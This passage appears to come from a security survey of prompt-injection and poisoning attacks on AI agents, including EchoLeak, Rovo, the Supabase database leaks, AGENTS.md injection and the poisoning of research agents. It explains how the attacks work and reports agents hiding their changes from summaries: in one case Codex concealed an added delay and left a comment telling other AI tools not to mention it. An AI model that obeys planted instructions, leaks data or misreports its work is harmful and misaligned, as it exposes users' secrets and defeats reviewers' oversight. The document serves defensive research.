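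The closest test of this is LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*, a March 2026 audit of Context Hub, a service that supplies coding agents with documentation written by volunteers. Mickey Shmueli, who develops a rival service called LAP, wrote two poisoned guides for adding payment and banking features to an app. Each guide included a package that didn't exist and told the agent to list it as a requirement in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads in later sessions. He served the guides from his own machine, so nobody else received them, and ran Claude Code 240 times with three sizes of Claude model.

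| Model | Added the fake package to the code | Warned the developer | Added it to CLAUDE.md |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 80 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 71 of 80 |
| Sonnet | 35 of 80 | 38 of 80 | 46 of 80 |
| Opus | 0 of 80 | 39 of 80 | 15 of 80 |

The agent could write files, but the attack counted as a success even if the agent installed nothing. A real attacker would register the package name and wait for a developer to install it. Most of this result also applies to read-only agents, because they could recommend the same code in their answers. The CLAUDE.md result applies to them only if a developer also accepts the suggested change to that file.

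The test favoured the attacker, because the system prompt told the agent to follow the documentation's setup steps. LAP also doesn't give the models' version numbers. The models still differed greatly, and a team that uses a small model to save money on documentation questions would have had no warning. In some runs Sonnet warned about the package but added it anyway, much as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with a suspicious command in LogJack.

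Context7, a more widely used documentation service, had a real flaw of this kind. Coding assistants query it over MCP for up-to-date guides, and Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports more than eight million downloads. Noma Security found that the service's "Custom AI Instructions" feature passed an attacker's text to the assistant unfiltered. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail*, a routine documentation request could then lead an agent to send out stored credentials and delete files. Upstash, which runs Context7, published a fix in February 2026.

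Infosecurity Magazine calls the flaw critical, while the vulnerability tracker VulnCheck rates it medium, at 6.4 out of 10. VulnCheck's score is based on no harm to Context7 and severe harm to connected systems. The damage therefore depends heavily on what the connected agent can do. Read-only permission would prevent the deletion but not necessarily the theft.

### Instruction files that load automatically

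An agent usually opens a README because it needs something from it, whereas AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for coding agents, loads automatically (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, *Authority Is Not a String*, 2026). CLAUDE.md and Cursor's rule files serve the same purpose. The security company Prompt Security points out that the AGENTS.md specification has no security model and does not distinguish documentation from privileged instructions.

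Mitiga's *AI Agent Supply-Chain Malware in Instruction Files* (2026) reports a scan of more than 50,000 instruction and configuration files from over 7,000 public repositories. The scan found a live case in which a file instructed the agent to copy the developer's prompts to an outsider, along with settings that sent all Claude traffic through a third party. It also found more than 1,230 exposed keys and tokens, which are mostly a sign of carelessness. Mitiga doesn't say how many files were malicious and didn't measure whether anyone was harmed. The collection also included attack files that its own researchers had made.

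Mitiga's *PromptLogger* describes six real cases in which instruction files in public repositories made agents record prompts, responses and access tokens and send them to an attacker. One public repository with such instructions had a harmless README, so a developer who read only that file would have found nothing wrong. A read-only agent that can make web requests could leak data in the same way.

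Other attacks only need the agent to give a wrong answer. *GitInject* (2026) examines agents that review proposed code changes on GitHub. The attacker includes an instruction file in the proposed change, and the review agent loads it as trusted guidance from the project. The agent may then leak secrets or overlook a bug. Overlooking a bug requires no permissions, so that result applies fully to read-only reviewers. The setup is common. In September 2026, a search of GitHub found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's version of this tool. An operator could load instruction files only from the project's approved code, so that an attacker would first have to get a change accepted.

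That precaution wouldn't stop the attack in NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, because the malicious file never passes through review. NVIDIA's security testers created a software package that wrote its own AGENTS.md when Codex built the project. Codex then added a five-minute delay to the program and didn't mention it when describing the change. Codex also added a comment telling other AI tools not to mention the delay, and the automatic summary left it out.

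OpenAI decided in August 2025 not to change anything, reasoning that a malicious package can already do as much harm on its own. That reasoning holds for the delay, which the package could have caused directly. The misleading summary is a further problem because it removes the reviewer's best chance of noticing. This problem also affects read-only agents, since a summariser only reads and writes text.

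An instruction file can arrive separately from a project. In October 2026, Forever Security reported finding a planted AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder, with instructions to install a known malicious package. According to Marc David's *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (2026), Forever stopped the agent before any code ran but couldn't establish how the file got there. In Forever's tests, similar files hijacked Codex and Claude Code.

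Some instruction files include commands that can run before the model reads them. Datadog Security Labs explains that Claude Code's skills, which are reusable instructions for particular tasks, can contain shell commands that the harness runs to fill in the text. The agent might therefore run a stranger's commands even if an administrator has removed every tool that lets the model modify files or systems. A separate setting turns this feature off.

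### Whether people or detectors notice the planted step

Kao and colleagues asked 15 people, mostly graduate students with technical backgrounds, to review three README files each and mark anything unclear or unnecessary. None identified a planted instruction as suspicious. Participants did not comment on the instruction in just over half of the 45 reviews, and in 40% they objected only to its grammar or phrasing. In the remaining few, they had a vague sense that something was wrong.

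The researchers deliberately avoided mentioning security, so they measured whether people notice an attack without being prompted. A developer deciding whether to run a command has more reason to be careful. Even so, this part of the study applies directly to read-only agents, and it suggests that a reviewer who opens the original page may notice nothing odd.

Automatic detection worked better than the paper's conclusion suggests. Of the 12 rule-based scanners, eight caught nothing. Three caught at least 90% of the planted instructions in README files but also flagged 70% to 90% of clean files, and the last flagged 30% of all files. Language models did much better when Kao and colleagues simply asked them whether a file was safe. GPT-4o and o3 caught 90% of the planted instructions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 80%, all without false alarms, although Gemini 2.5 Flash caught none. The figures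 are all multiples of ten, which suggests a small sample.

The best model caught only 30% of the instructions placed on linked pages. The models probably saw only the README, not the linked page, so a harness that checked every page before the agent read it might do better. But instructions to send away a private file are fairly easy to recognise, and a detector would have much more trouble with instructions to install an unnecessary package or weaken a setting.

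### Pinned versions, signatures and source links

NVIDIA recommends pinning, which means always installing the same version of a package, to protect against malicious updates. Pinning doesn't help if the package is already malicious when the agent first recommends it. It can also fail if someone changes a version's contents without changing its number. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that on 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace supplied tampered copies of two numbered versions of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. Someone who had pinned one of those versions could still have received a bad copy. A cryptographic hash (a short code computed from a file's exact contents) would catch the substitution if the hash had been computed from a genuine copy.

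Pinning a README leaves a similar gap, because its steps may fetch something that changes later. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, in which the repository contained no obvious malicious code. A routine error message included a suggested fix, which ran a script that fetched its real instructions from a DNS record. Anyone who reviewed or pinned the repository would have approved it, and a developer who followed the steps by hand would have run the same script.

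Signing documentation shows who published it. LAP proposes that Context Hub stop letting contributors label their own documentation as official and instead require cryptographic proof that the publisher owns the relevant domain. This would stop a stranger from posing as a payment company, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from signing the README of their own project or publishing through a maintainer's stolen account.

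Maintainers could catch some of this in review, but only if they look for it. Shmueli found that Context Hub often accepted documentation within hours, while proposed security fixes received no review. According to SC Media, he told The Register that the process seemed to favour volume over security and that he had found no sign of automatic scanning. Much documentation has no reviewer at all. Abbi Labs' *531 websites served AI coding agents a "backup" file* summarises a December 2026 finding by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 that 531 domains carried the same page for coding agents. The page was presented as a backup guide and instructed agents to copy a project's entire history to an unfamiliar server. Unit 42 doesn't know whether any agent complied. A read-only agent couldn't make the copy, but it might well recommend regular backups.

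Showing the reviewer which page each step came from would help most when the source is unexpected, for example when a package for a payment service appears only in a volunteer's guide. The harness, rather than the model, should record the source, because planted text can instruct the model to omit it. If the attacker's step is in the project's own README, the reviewer will see the source they expect, which may make the step more convincing. A program could also look up the age and owner of each recommended package. That would reveal a package name registered last week, but not an established package whose owner had lost control of it.

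## Copilot, Rovo and database assistants: leaks of what the agent can read

An agent can leak data before anyone reads its answer, whereas a planted step in a README usually does harm only when a developer carries it out. A leak requires all three parts of the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and an output channel, meaning any path by which the agent's text can reach an outsider.

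An agent with no tools that write can still leak data, because many reading tools have to send text somewhere to work, as Ayush Paul's attack on Claude's page-fetching tool showed. A search sends its search words to whoever runs the search service. This matters little when the agent searches the company's own logs, but more when it queries an outside documentation service. Even looking up a domain name can send a few words to a server that the domain's owner runs.

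The agent's answer can also leak data the agent has read. If the program that displays the answer loads images automatically, it requests each image from whatever address the model wrote, and that address can contain the data.

### EchoLeak: one email to a Copilot user

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that they could steal data from a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending a single email. To answer a question, Copilot searches the user's mailbox, files, internal company sites and Teams chats, and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4, which is far less capable than the models of December 2026. The most detailed account is Ravia (2025), *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

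The attacker could send the email from any address. Its instructions seemed to be for the employee who received it, and it never mentioned AI. Microsoft's classifier for detecting prompt injection in incoming text didn't flag the email.

The email had no effect until Copilot's search selected it. Such searches commonly represent the meaning of each passage as a list of numbers and pick the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the user's question. An email about one subject would match very few questions. Aim Labs therefore wrote a long email with many sections, each with a heading on a common office subject, such as onboarding or leave of absence, followed by the attack instructions. A search system that splits long texts into passages would have many chances to select one of them. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but doesn't say how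 often. This technique is a way around an obstacle seen in the Emerging Evaluations Project's tests, where the search step sometimes kept a lone poisoned log entry from reaching the model.

Once the email was in the model's input, the email's instructions were to find the most sensitive information in that input and put it in the address of an image on the attacker's server. The information could come from earlier in the chat or from any document that Copilot had retrieved, so what the attacker could obtain depended partly on what the user asked about.

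When Copilot displayed the answer, the user's browser tried to load the image, and this request delivered the information. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the user would have seen what looked like a broken image or link. The email also contained an instruction to its reader not to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot didn't cite it as a source.

Two other safeguards should have stopped the image. Copilot removed outside links and images from its answers, but it recognised only the most common way of writing them in Markdown, the formatting language that chatbots use, and let a second way through. The browser also had a list of domains from which the page could load images. The attacker's server wasn't on it, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address on request. The browser contacted this service, which then contacted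 the attacker's server.

Aim Labs calls the attack "zero-click" because the user doesn't have to click anything, although they do have to ask Copilot a question. Copilot only searched, read and answered, so the result applies fully to read-only agents.

### Microsoft's fix and a second leak

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft, which began fixing it in the spring and finished in May 2025, according to Reddy and Gujral's timeline. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It disclosed the flaw on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Aim Security gave the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 in SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it.

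Aim's accounts differ on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia wrote that, as far as the team knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. But Aim Security's *EchoLeak* says in its FAQ that companies could configure Copilot to ignore external emails, or use labels meant to prevent data loss. Ignoring external emails would surely have worked, because Copilot would never have read the attacker's instructions, but it would also make the assistant much less useful to anyone who deals with customers.

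Ravia argues that the main warning sign was an email from outside the company referring to data from inside it, which he calls an "LLM scope violation". A rule against this is sensible, but a model that receives everything as one stream of text can't reliably enforce it. Reddy and Gujral suggest putting tags around outside content and telling the model not to obey it, but the model can't reliably enforce that either. Enforcing the rule requires software outside the model that tracks where each piece of data came from, as CaMeL and similar designs do.

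A year later the security company Varonis described another Copilot leak in *SearchLeak* (2026). This one required the user to click a link sent by the attacker. The link led to Microsoft's own site and contained instructions in the part of the address that normally holds a search query. Copilot followed the instructions, found an email and put its title in the address of an image. Because the instructions arrived as if the user had typed them, a filter on retrieved documents would have missed them.

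Microsoft had again built a safeguard against such images, but it turned them into plain text only after Copilot had finished writing the answer. The browser loaded the image while the answer was still appearing. The attacker got past the list of permitted domains by sending the request through Bing's image search, which fetches pictures from addresses that users supply.

Microsoft has patched this flaw too. Leaking even an email's title can do harm, because titles often contain one-time login codes. The attacks used different Microsoft services to reach the same kind of outside server, so the Teams service in EchoLeak was not an isolated oversight. Varonis recommends checking every permitted domain for services that fetch URLs on request.

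### Rovo: a web search setting that left the web open

Stealing data from Rovo, an agent made by the software company Atlassian, took much less ingenuity. Rovo works across Atlassian's products, including Jira, which holds tickets, and Confluence, which holds documents. The security company PromptArmor published the attack in 2026 in *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*.

In the demonstration, a user uploads a guide to organising a ticket backlog, unaware that it contains hidden instructions, and asks Rovo to organise their own backlog. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, as the task requires. The hidden instructions then lead it to add the contents of tickets and documents to a URL on the attacker's website and open that URL with its web-page reader. The attacker finds the data in the website's log. No step requires approval, and a user who reopens the chat later sees only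 some suggested changes to tickets.

The attack worked even when the organisation had turned off web search for Rovo, because that setting did not disable the tool that opens search results. Rovo could still open any address it already had, though an administrator could easily assume that the setting kept it off the web. Opening pages was more dangerous than searching, because it sends a request directly to whoever owns the site rather than to a search company.

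PromptArmor found no check on URLs that Rovo built itself, so Rovo would open one with entire documents attached. Claude's tool did check such URLs, which forced Paul to spell out the data letter by letter. Rovo also displayed images in its answers by loading them from URLs, so removing its page-opening tool would have left another way to leak data.

PromptArmor reported the flaws on 23 May. Atlassian acknowledged the report but didn't respond to several follow-ups over more than two months, and Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published. The demonstration doesn't include a success rate. An administrator can test for the channel without attack text by asking an agent to open an address on a server they control, then checking that server's log.

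Rovo can do more than read, but the leak used only its search and page-opening tools, so the result also applies to read-only agents that can open web pages.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

PromptArmor warns that an attacker could steal anything Rovo had access to, including data from other products connected to it. Many agents use an account with far more access than the task needs.

The best-known example involves Supabase, which hosts databases for app developers. In 2025 the security company General Analysis described an attack in which a developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets in a Supabase database. One ticket, from an attacker, contains an instruction to read a table of access tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. Cursor does so, and the attacker reads the tokens in the ticket.

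The database had row-level security, rules that determine which rows of a table each account can see, so a customer could see only their own tickets. But Cursor connected through an account called "service_role", to which those rules don't apply (Willison, 2025, *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*). The program that received the attacker's words could therefore read the whole database.

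Supabase objected in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that an MCP connection doesn't bypass row-level security, but conceded that the account in this case had higher privileges. The distinction is technically correct but makes no difference to the people whose tokens leak. Supabase also said that no customer had reported such a leak.

In July 2026, Manifold Security demonstrated a similar problem in Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service where companies keep code, tasks and internal documentation. According to *Invisible Ink* (2026), from the security company Secure.com, the attacker hides text in the description of a proposed code change. Browsers don't display the text, but an agent reviewing the change receives it. The agent uses the developer's credentials, which often cover several projects.

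*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that hidden text led an agent to fetch a wiki page from another project and post it where the attacker could read it. The text also told the agent to leave these steps out of its summary. Microsoft had a safeguard that marked outside text as untrusted, but applied it unevenly.

Without permission to post comments, the agent couldn't have published the page. But it could still have read the page and quoted it in its review, and a developer who pasted that review into the discussion would have published the quote. In GitLab's arrangement, a second agent posts the first one's analysis, so it would have published the quote automatically.

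### What Supabase's read-only mode removes and leaves

Supabase's read-only mode for AI agents runs their queries as a database user that cannot write, and turns off the other tools that make changes. In the ticket attack, this would have stopped Cursor from posting the tokens. Willison says the mode removes the attacker's output channel, but he still calls the remaining risk enormous.

In read-only mode, the agent can still query the tables open to that user, read the logs of several services and retrieve the code of small programs that run on Supabase's servers. Unless the developer also limits the connection to one project, the agent can reach every project in the organisation. The basic connection address in Supabase's README includes neither restriction, although the company recommends both and adds them to addresses its dashboard generates.

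In read-only mode, the attacker's ticket could therefore still cause the model to read the tokens and include them in its answer. To obtain them, the attacker would need another channel, such as a second tool that opens web pages or a developer who copies the answer into the ticket. Supabase acknowledges that prompt injection "remains the number one concern" even in this mode.

Supabase also surrounds query results with warnings not to follow instructions inside them. It tested these warnings on weaker models and experimented with classifiers, and found that the measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. Its main advice is never to connect an agent to a production database, which holds real customers' data. Developers building an app can follow this advice, but an agent that investigates faults in the live system could do little without that access.

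### A read-only database that accepted writes

Supabase's read-only mode relies on an account that has no right to write. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, the security company TrendAI tested a connector that used a weaker method. The connector lets agents query PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, and had been downloaded more than 100,000 times. It put each query inside a read-only transaction, during which the database refuses any change. But the database also accepts several commands in one message, so an agent could send one command that ended the transaction and then another that wrote to the database. The second command worked because the connector's account had the right to write.

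TrendAI used this flaw against a simulated support desk. The attacker's ticket read like an internal procedure. The agent's first query collected every login token and access key from a table that customers couldn't see, and the second copied them into the ticket's comments, where the attacker could read them by opening the ticket.

Datadog Security Labs had found the flaw in Anthropic's original version of the connector, which was no longer maintained, and disclosed it in August 2025. A copy remained available from Docker, a company that distributes ready-to-run software, until TrendAI reported it in January 2026. If the operator had given the connector an account without write permission, the second command would have failed.

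However, a truly read-only account wouldn't have fully protected this support desk. The agent's job was to answer customers, so in practice a person or program would have to deliver its replies. The agent could have put the tokens in an ordinary reply without breaking any database restriction, and the same risk exists for any agent whose proposals go to outsiders.

In TrendAI's passport test, a customer uploads a passport image to a simulated bank, and an agent extracts the details for the customer to check. Hidden text in the attacker's image leads the agent to fill the issuing authority field with details from other people's passports, which the attacker then reads on the confirmation page. This agent wrote to the database, but an agent that only read the database and passed the extracted details to another program could leak the same data.

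TrendAI tried 200 attack texts on 13 models. It reports that most major vendors had at least one model that leaked some data in response to at least one text. This gives little idea of the usual risk, because a single leak was enough to count a vendor. TrendAI explains the leaks by a difference in access. The customer could see only one record, while the agent acting on the customer's text could see all of them. TrendAI also got agents to encrypt a database's customer email addresses, which they could not have done without write permission.

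### One ticket under two accounts

A made-up example shows how the account and the output channel combine. A customer of an online shop files a ticket about a missing parcel. The ticket also contains planted instructions for the agent to find other customers' addresses and any access keys, and to put them in an image URL. The shop's database has 40 tables. The table below assumes the worst case, in which the model follows every instruction.

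| What the account can read | Images and web requests allowed | Images and web requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 tables | The attacker receives other customers' addresses and any stored keys before anyone reads the answer | The data may appear in the answer, and reaches the attacker if someone includes it in a reply |
| Only the current ticket | The attacker receives their own ticket and anything else in the model's input | The attacker receives nothing, though the answer may still be wrong |

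An agent whose account can read only the ticket can still leak private information through an open channel, because the ticket may contain private staff notes and the system prompt may describe internal systems. The operator should therefore also keep the notes out of the agent's input.

The shop's agent can read 40 tables but can't load images or make web requests, so the shop relies on whoever sends the reply to catch leaked data. An employee would probably notice a list of strangers' addresses, but might miss a single access key in a block of technical details. The answer may also stay in the agent's chat history, where employees not authorized to see the data could read it.

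The shop should restrict the account before making the other changes, because that restriction still works if the attacker finds a channel that nobody thought of, as happened twice with Copilot. Blocking channels protects only against the ones on the operator's list.

To find the parcel, the agent needs to read the customer's orders and deliveries as well as the ticket. That might mean access to three tables, limited to this customer's rows. With access limited this way, an attacker who succeeds learns mostly what they could have seen by logging in.

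An agent that investigates a failing checkout needs errors from many customers, so its account must have much broader access. The shop has to rely more on removing private details from the data and on closing the output channels.

### Restricting the account

The most direct way to restrict an account is to issue separate credentials for each task. When a customer's ticket arrives, the harness requests a credential that expires after a few minutes and covers only that customer's records. The harness must take the customer's number from the ticket system, not from the model, because planted text could make the model supply another customer's number. This follows the rule, cited in the NCSC article, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing.

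Supabase tells developers who register their own app for its MCP server to grant the app write access to every available category, though it plans to offer narrower permissions later. For such an app, read-only mode depends on a connection setting, and the credential still has write access.

The database can enforce the limit on rows. According to Supabase's *Row Level Security*, PostgreSQL first checks whether an account may use a table and then which rows it may use. On existing Supabase projects, new tables in the default schema start with every privilege granted, even to signed-out visitors, so protection depends on the row rules unless the developer removes those privileges.

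An operator can also undo row-level security by giving the agent an account that is exempt from it. PostgreSQL includes a predefined role that can read every table. Row-level security still applies to this role, but the documentation notes that an administrator may wish to exempt the accounts that use it. A read-only agent with that exemption could read every customer's records. For an agent that looks for patterns, a safer choice is a prepared summary, such as the number of errors per hour for each page, with no names or addresses.

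Operators can also remove secrets from what the agent reads. When something fails, programs often log the entire request, including the token that identifies the user. Software can replace tokens and keys before storing the log entry, because many have a recognisable format and investigating a fault rarely requires the actual value. Software can't reliably find secrets in ordinary sentences, such as a password a customer typed into a ticket. The demonstrations by General Analysis and TrendAI both targeted a table of tokens in the same database as the tickets. Moving those tokens to a separate store would have put them out of the agent's reach.

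### Closing the output channels

Copilot's filters failed because one didn't recognise every way to embed an image and the other acted too late. A display that never loads an image from an address the model wrote avoids both problems. If users need charts, the program can draw them from the company's own data. Links can appear as plain text with the full address visible, as in Google's fix for Gemini Cloud Assist.

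These changes don't affect the agent's own web requests. A firewall outside the agent can restrict those to a fixed list of servers. This would have stopped Rovo from contacting the attacker's site, whatever the web search setting did. It wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, where the user's browser made the request, so an operator has to restrict both the agent's requests and the browser's.

The list should name particular services rather than whole domains. Copilot's page could load images from any SharePoint site, including an attacker's. Aim Labs also found a leak through such a site, but it worked only if the user accepted an invitation to the site. The list should also leave out any service that fetches or forwards an address for whoever asks, like those in Teams and Bing.

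An operator can restrict the tools further by having them accept a ticket number or document name instead of a web address. If the agent needs outside documentation, the harness can download a copy in advance for the agent to search, so the search terms never leave the company. The copy may still contain planted text, and it will go out of date.

Supabase recommends that a person approve each tool call, but warns that people tire of approving them and that part of the request may be off the screen. Approval might have stopped the Rovo leak, because a careful user could have noticed an unfamiliar website in the request, followed by the text of their own tickets. In EchoLeak there was nothing to approve, because the browser sent the data when it displayed the answer.

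## Research agents: false facts with no hidden instruction

A research agent searches for material on a question, reads it and writes a report. An attacker may be able to change the report without giving the agent any instructions, by putting a false statement, or a true one that leaves out the important part, on a page the agent reads. AIOpsDoom did this with false diagnoses in logs. On the open web, the attacker may only need to post a comment.

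A filter that looks for instructions finds nothing in such a comment. It might catch the NCSC's example of a CV with a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. But if the candidate invents a degree instead, the CV contains only ordinary statements about education, and nobody can tell that one is false without asking the university.

This helps explain why detectors missed most of AIOpsDoom's texts. In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) point out that one detector, DataSentinel, raises an alarm only if a text diverts a model from a test instruction, which a false claim doesn't do.

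### Thirteen words on a page that agents keep finding

Research agents run many different searches but often find the same few pages. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested whether an outsider could exploit this. The three Cornell Tech researchers put 176 questions to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, and recorded every page their searches returned. The questions were rewordings of a few common requests, such as how to cancel a Comcast internet contract. Pages from Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and similar sites made up 17% to 23% of the results. One YouTube video appeared in the results for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners.

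For each agent and topic, the researchers chose the user-written page that had come up most often. They added about 13 words to the search engine's short extract from that page. The words praised something that doesn't exist, such as a dating app called SilverPath or a cryptocurrency called BananaCoin. The researchers' software inserted the words into the search results on the way to the agent, so they were never posted online where the public could see them.

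All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, from July 2024.

| Agent | Received the planted words | Named the invented item | Named it, counting only runs that received the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 38% to 51%, which matches the last column and so counts only runs in which the search found the poisoned page. Over all runs, the reports named the invented item 22% to 37% of the time. Not every report that named the item recommended it. One only noted that some customers had turned to an invented cancellation service.

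An attacker on the real web might succeed less often, because someone who posts a comment can't choose which words the search engine shows, and the researchers had picked their pages using the same questions they later tested. A second test removed the first of these advantages by giving the agents entire Reddit threads, with about 130 words added at the end of up to three threads per topic. The agents still named the invented item in 18% to 31% of runs, so the attack doesn't depend on the extract.

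The agents included the planted claims in their reports more often for some topics than for others. Among runs that received the planted text, an invented roadside-assistance firm appeared in 45% to 100% of reports and the invented cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%, depending on the agent.

Zhang and colleagues didn't attack any commercial agents, because they would have had to publish the false text. They did find that user-written pages accounted for 12% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports, but only three of 748 in OpenAI's. OpenAI's agent may be much harder to reach through such pages, or it may read them without citing them.

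Companies already try to influence chatbots like this. According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, moderators of a biohacking forum said sellers of peptides and hormone treatments had spammed it so that chatbots would pick up their posts. The Cornell Tech researchers then put 460 questions about supplements and similar substances to Co-STORM, and 10% of the reports named a compound that doesn't exist. Triedman told Indicator that testing such an attack costs two cents a run.

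Filters did poorly. One common kind discards text to which a language model assigns a low probability, because some older attacks used garbled strings of words. The planted sentences were more fluent than genuine comments, so this filter would have tended to remove the genuine ones. Blocking user-written sites did stop the attack. The researchers say this makes the reports worse, but an automatic grader's average score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the score doesn't reflect what forums contribute. That is plausible, particularly for an agent that investigates faults, since a forum may be the only source that discusses an obscure error message.

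These agents only searched, read and wrote, so the results apply fully to read-only agents.

### False data and normal quality scores

An attacker who controls the data behind a tool can mislead an agent more thoroughly, though this takes far more access than posting a comment. *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, from the small Qwen2.5-7B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model advised ten clients over 23 rounds, using one tool for market data on ten stocks and another for news.

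Every client had one session with correct data and one with false data. In the false sessions, the researchers reversed the risk ratings, so that Tesla appeared to be one of the safest stocks and Procter & Gamble one of the riskiest. They also altered the volatility and return figures to match and added three false headlines.

With false data, 65% to 93% of rounds included at least one stock that was too risky for the client, compared with 46% to 78% with correct data. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share rose from 78% to 93%. In its first advice to one cautious client, the model recommended four stocks from the two safest ratings when the data was correct, and three stocks whose true rating was the second riskiest when the data was false.

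The usual quality score hardly changed, because it measures how well each list of stocks agrees with an expert ranking that was the same for every client. A risky stock could score as well as a safe one, even when the agent recommended it to a client it didn't suit. When the researchers gave credit only for stocks that suited the client, the models kept 51% to 74% of their normal score. An operator who grades diagnoses on clarity and thoroughness could miss harm in the same way, because a false diagnosis can be both clear and thorough.

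Wu and colleagues report that, across 1,563 rounds with false data, no agent explicitly questioned whether the data was reliable. Their appendix, however, describes about five rounds in which Claude noticed that a risk rating seemed to be reversed, but accepted the stock anyway because the false volatility figures supported it. The agents had been instructed to base their answers on their tools, which developers often do to stop models from inventing facts. The researchers accept that this made trusting the data the expected behaviour.

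The agents gave advice but couldn't trade, so this result also applies to read-only agents. False data could distort the notes they kept on each client, but unsuitable advice was just as common when the researchers gave Claude the correct notes in every round.

### Prompt injection or ordinary misinformation

Researchers define prompt injection differently. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) define it in *PIArena* as planting an instruction, and say that an attack without one can "reduce to disinformation". The best argument for this narrow definition is that planted instructions and false information need different defences. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still accept a false page as true, as a person might. If every false page counted as prompt injection, it would be unclear what a prompt injection defence was supposed to stop.

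Their own tests support the distinction. They used Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, to answer questions from retrieved documents. SecAlign++, a defence that trains a model to resist planted instructions, cut the attack success rate from 49% to 5% when the planted text gave an order. When the text only supported a wrong answer, the rate fell from 81% to 58%. PIGuard, a detector, made no difference to the false answers. Another detector stopped nearly all of them, but it also blocked every harmless question in that test.

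The argument for a broader definition is that an attacker can use the same page to get the same result with either an instruction or a false claim. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) compares two messages from an airline ticket website. One tells the agent to ignore cheaper competitors. The other falsely promises to refund 90% of the price. Either could get the agent to choose the website, but only the first contains an instruction. Schlichtkrull gives the second kind a separate name, "attacks by content", but argues that it is also a security problem.

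It is also hard to tell a false fact from an instruction. Breitinger and colleagues describe a note saying that a file "has been verified irrelevant". A human investigator would read this as a claim to check, but a model might treat it as an order to skip the file. A defender can't tell from the words alone how a model will respond. One of the Cornell Tech texts told readers to "choose" an invented restaurant, which is wording any advertisement might use.

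The narrow definition is more useful for deciding what a filter can do, and the broad one for deciding what an operator must defend against. A read-only agent with no output channel can do harm only through its conclusions, so its security tests should include false claims as well as planted instructions.

### How far checking helps

Schlichtkrull argues that an agent should treat what it reads as a journalist would, by choosing which claims to check, searching for other evidence, assessing who is making the claim, deciding what to believe and explaining why. Researchers in automated fact-checking have worked on automating most of these steps for years.

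His experiment tested only a model's yes-or-no decision on whether it should pass a misleading text on to the user. He wrote 60 scenarios with the help of Claude Opus 4, covering fake charities, dubious investments, health claims and similar deceptions. In each, the model received a task and a misleading text. He then repeated the test, adding a sentence that refuted the text, a warning about its source, or both. The averages below are over all 19 models.

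| What the model received | Average share passed on | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| The misleading text alone | 88% | 62–98% |
| With a refutation | 39% | 3–77% |
| With a warning about the source | 15% | 0–50% |
| With both | 5% | 0–32% |

Claude Sonnet 4, which is now well out of date, had the best result without help. Warnings about the source worked better than refutations, perhaps because a warning gives the model a reason to discount the source's claim, while a refutation only adds a competing one.

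Schlichtkrull wrote the refutations and warnings himself, so these numbers measure how a model responds to a correct check, not whether it could produce one. He notes that the best fact-checking systems get only 60% to 65% of real claims right. All 60 texts were deceptive, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. An operator would need to know how many true documents the same warnings would make a model reject.

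Telling a model to be sceptical helped much less. Grok 3 relayed 70% of the texts when given most of its official prompt, and 65% (three fewer texts) when the prompt also included its warnings against blindly trusting sources.

Agents may do a poor job of checking information themselves. In Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well*, researchers gave search agents built on gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b a false document that fully answered a difficult question. The agents stopped exploring and tried to confirm the document. They often found no confirmation but gave the false answer anyway, with more confidence than usual. The agents gave the attacker's answer about 80% of the time when the researchers put the document straight into the search results. The larger model gave it 23% of the time when it had to find the document among more than 100,000 genuine ones.

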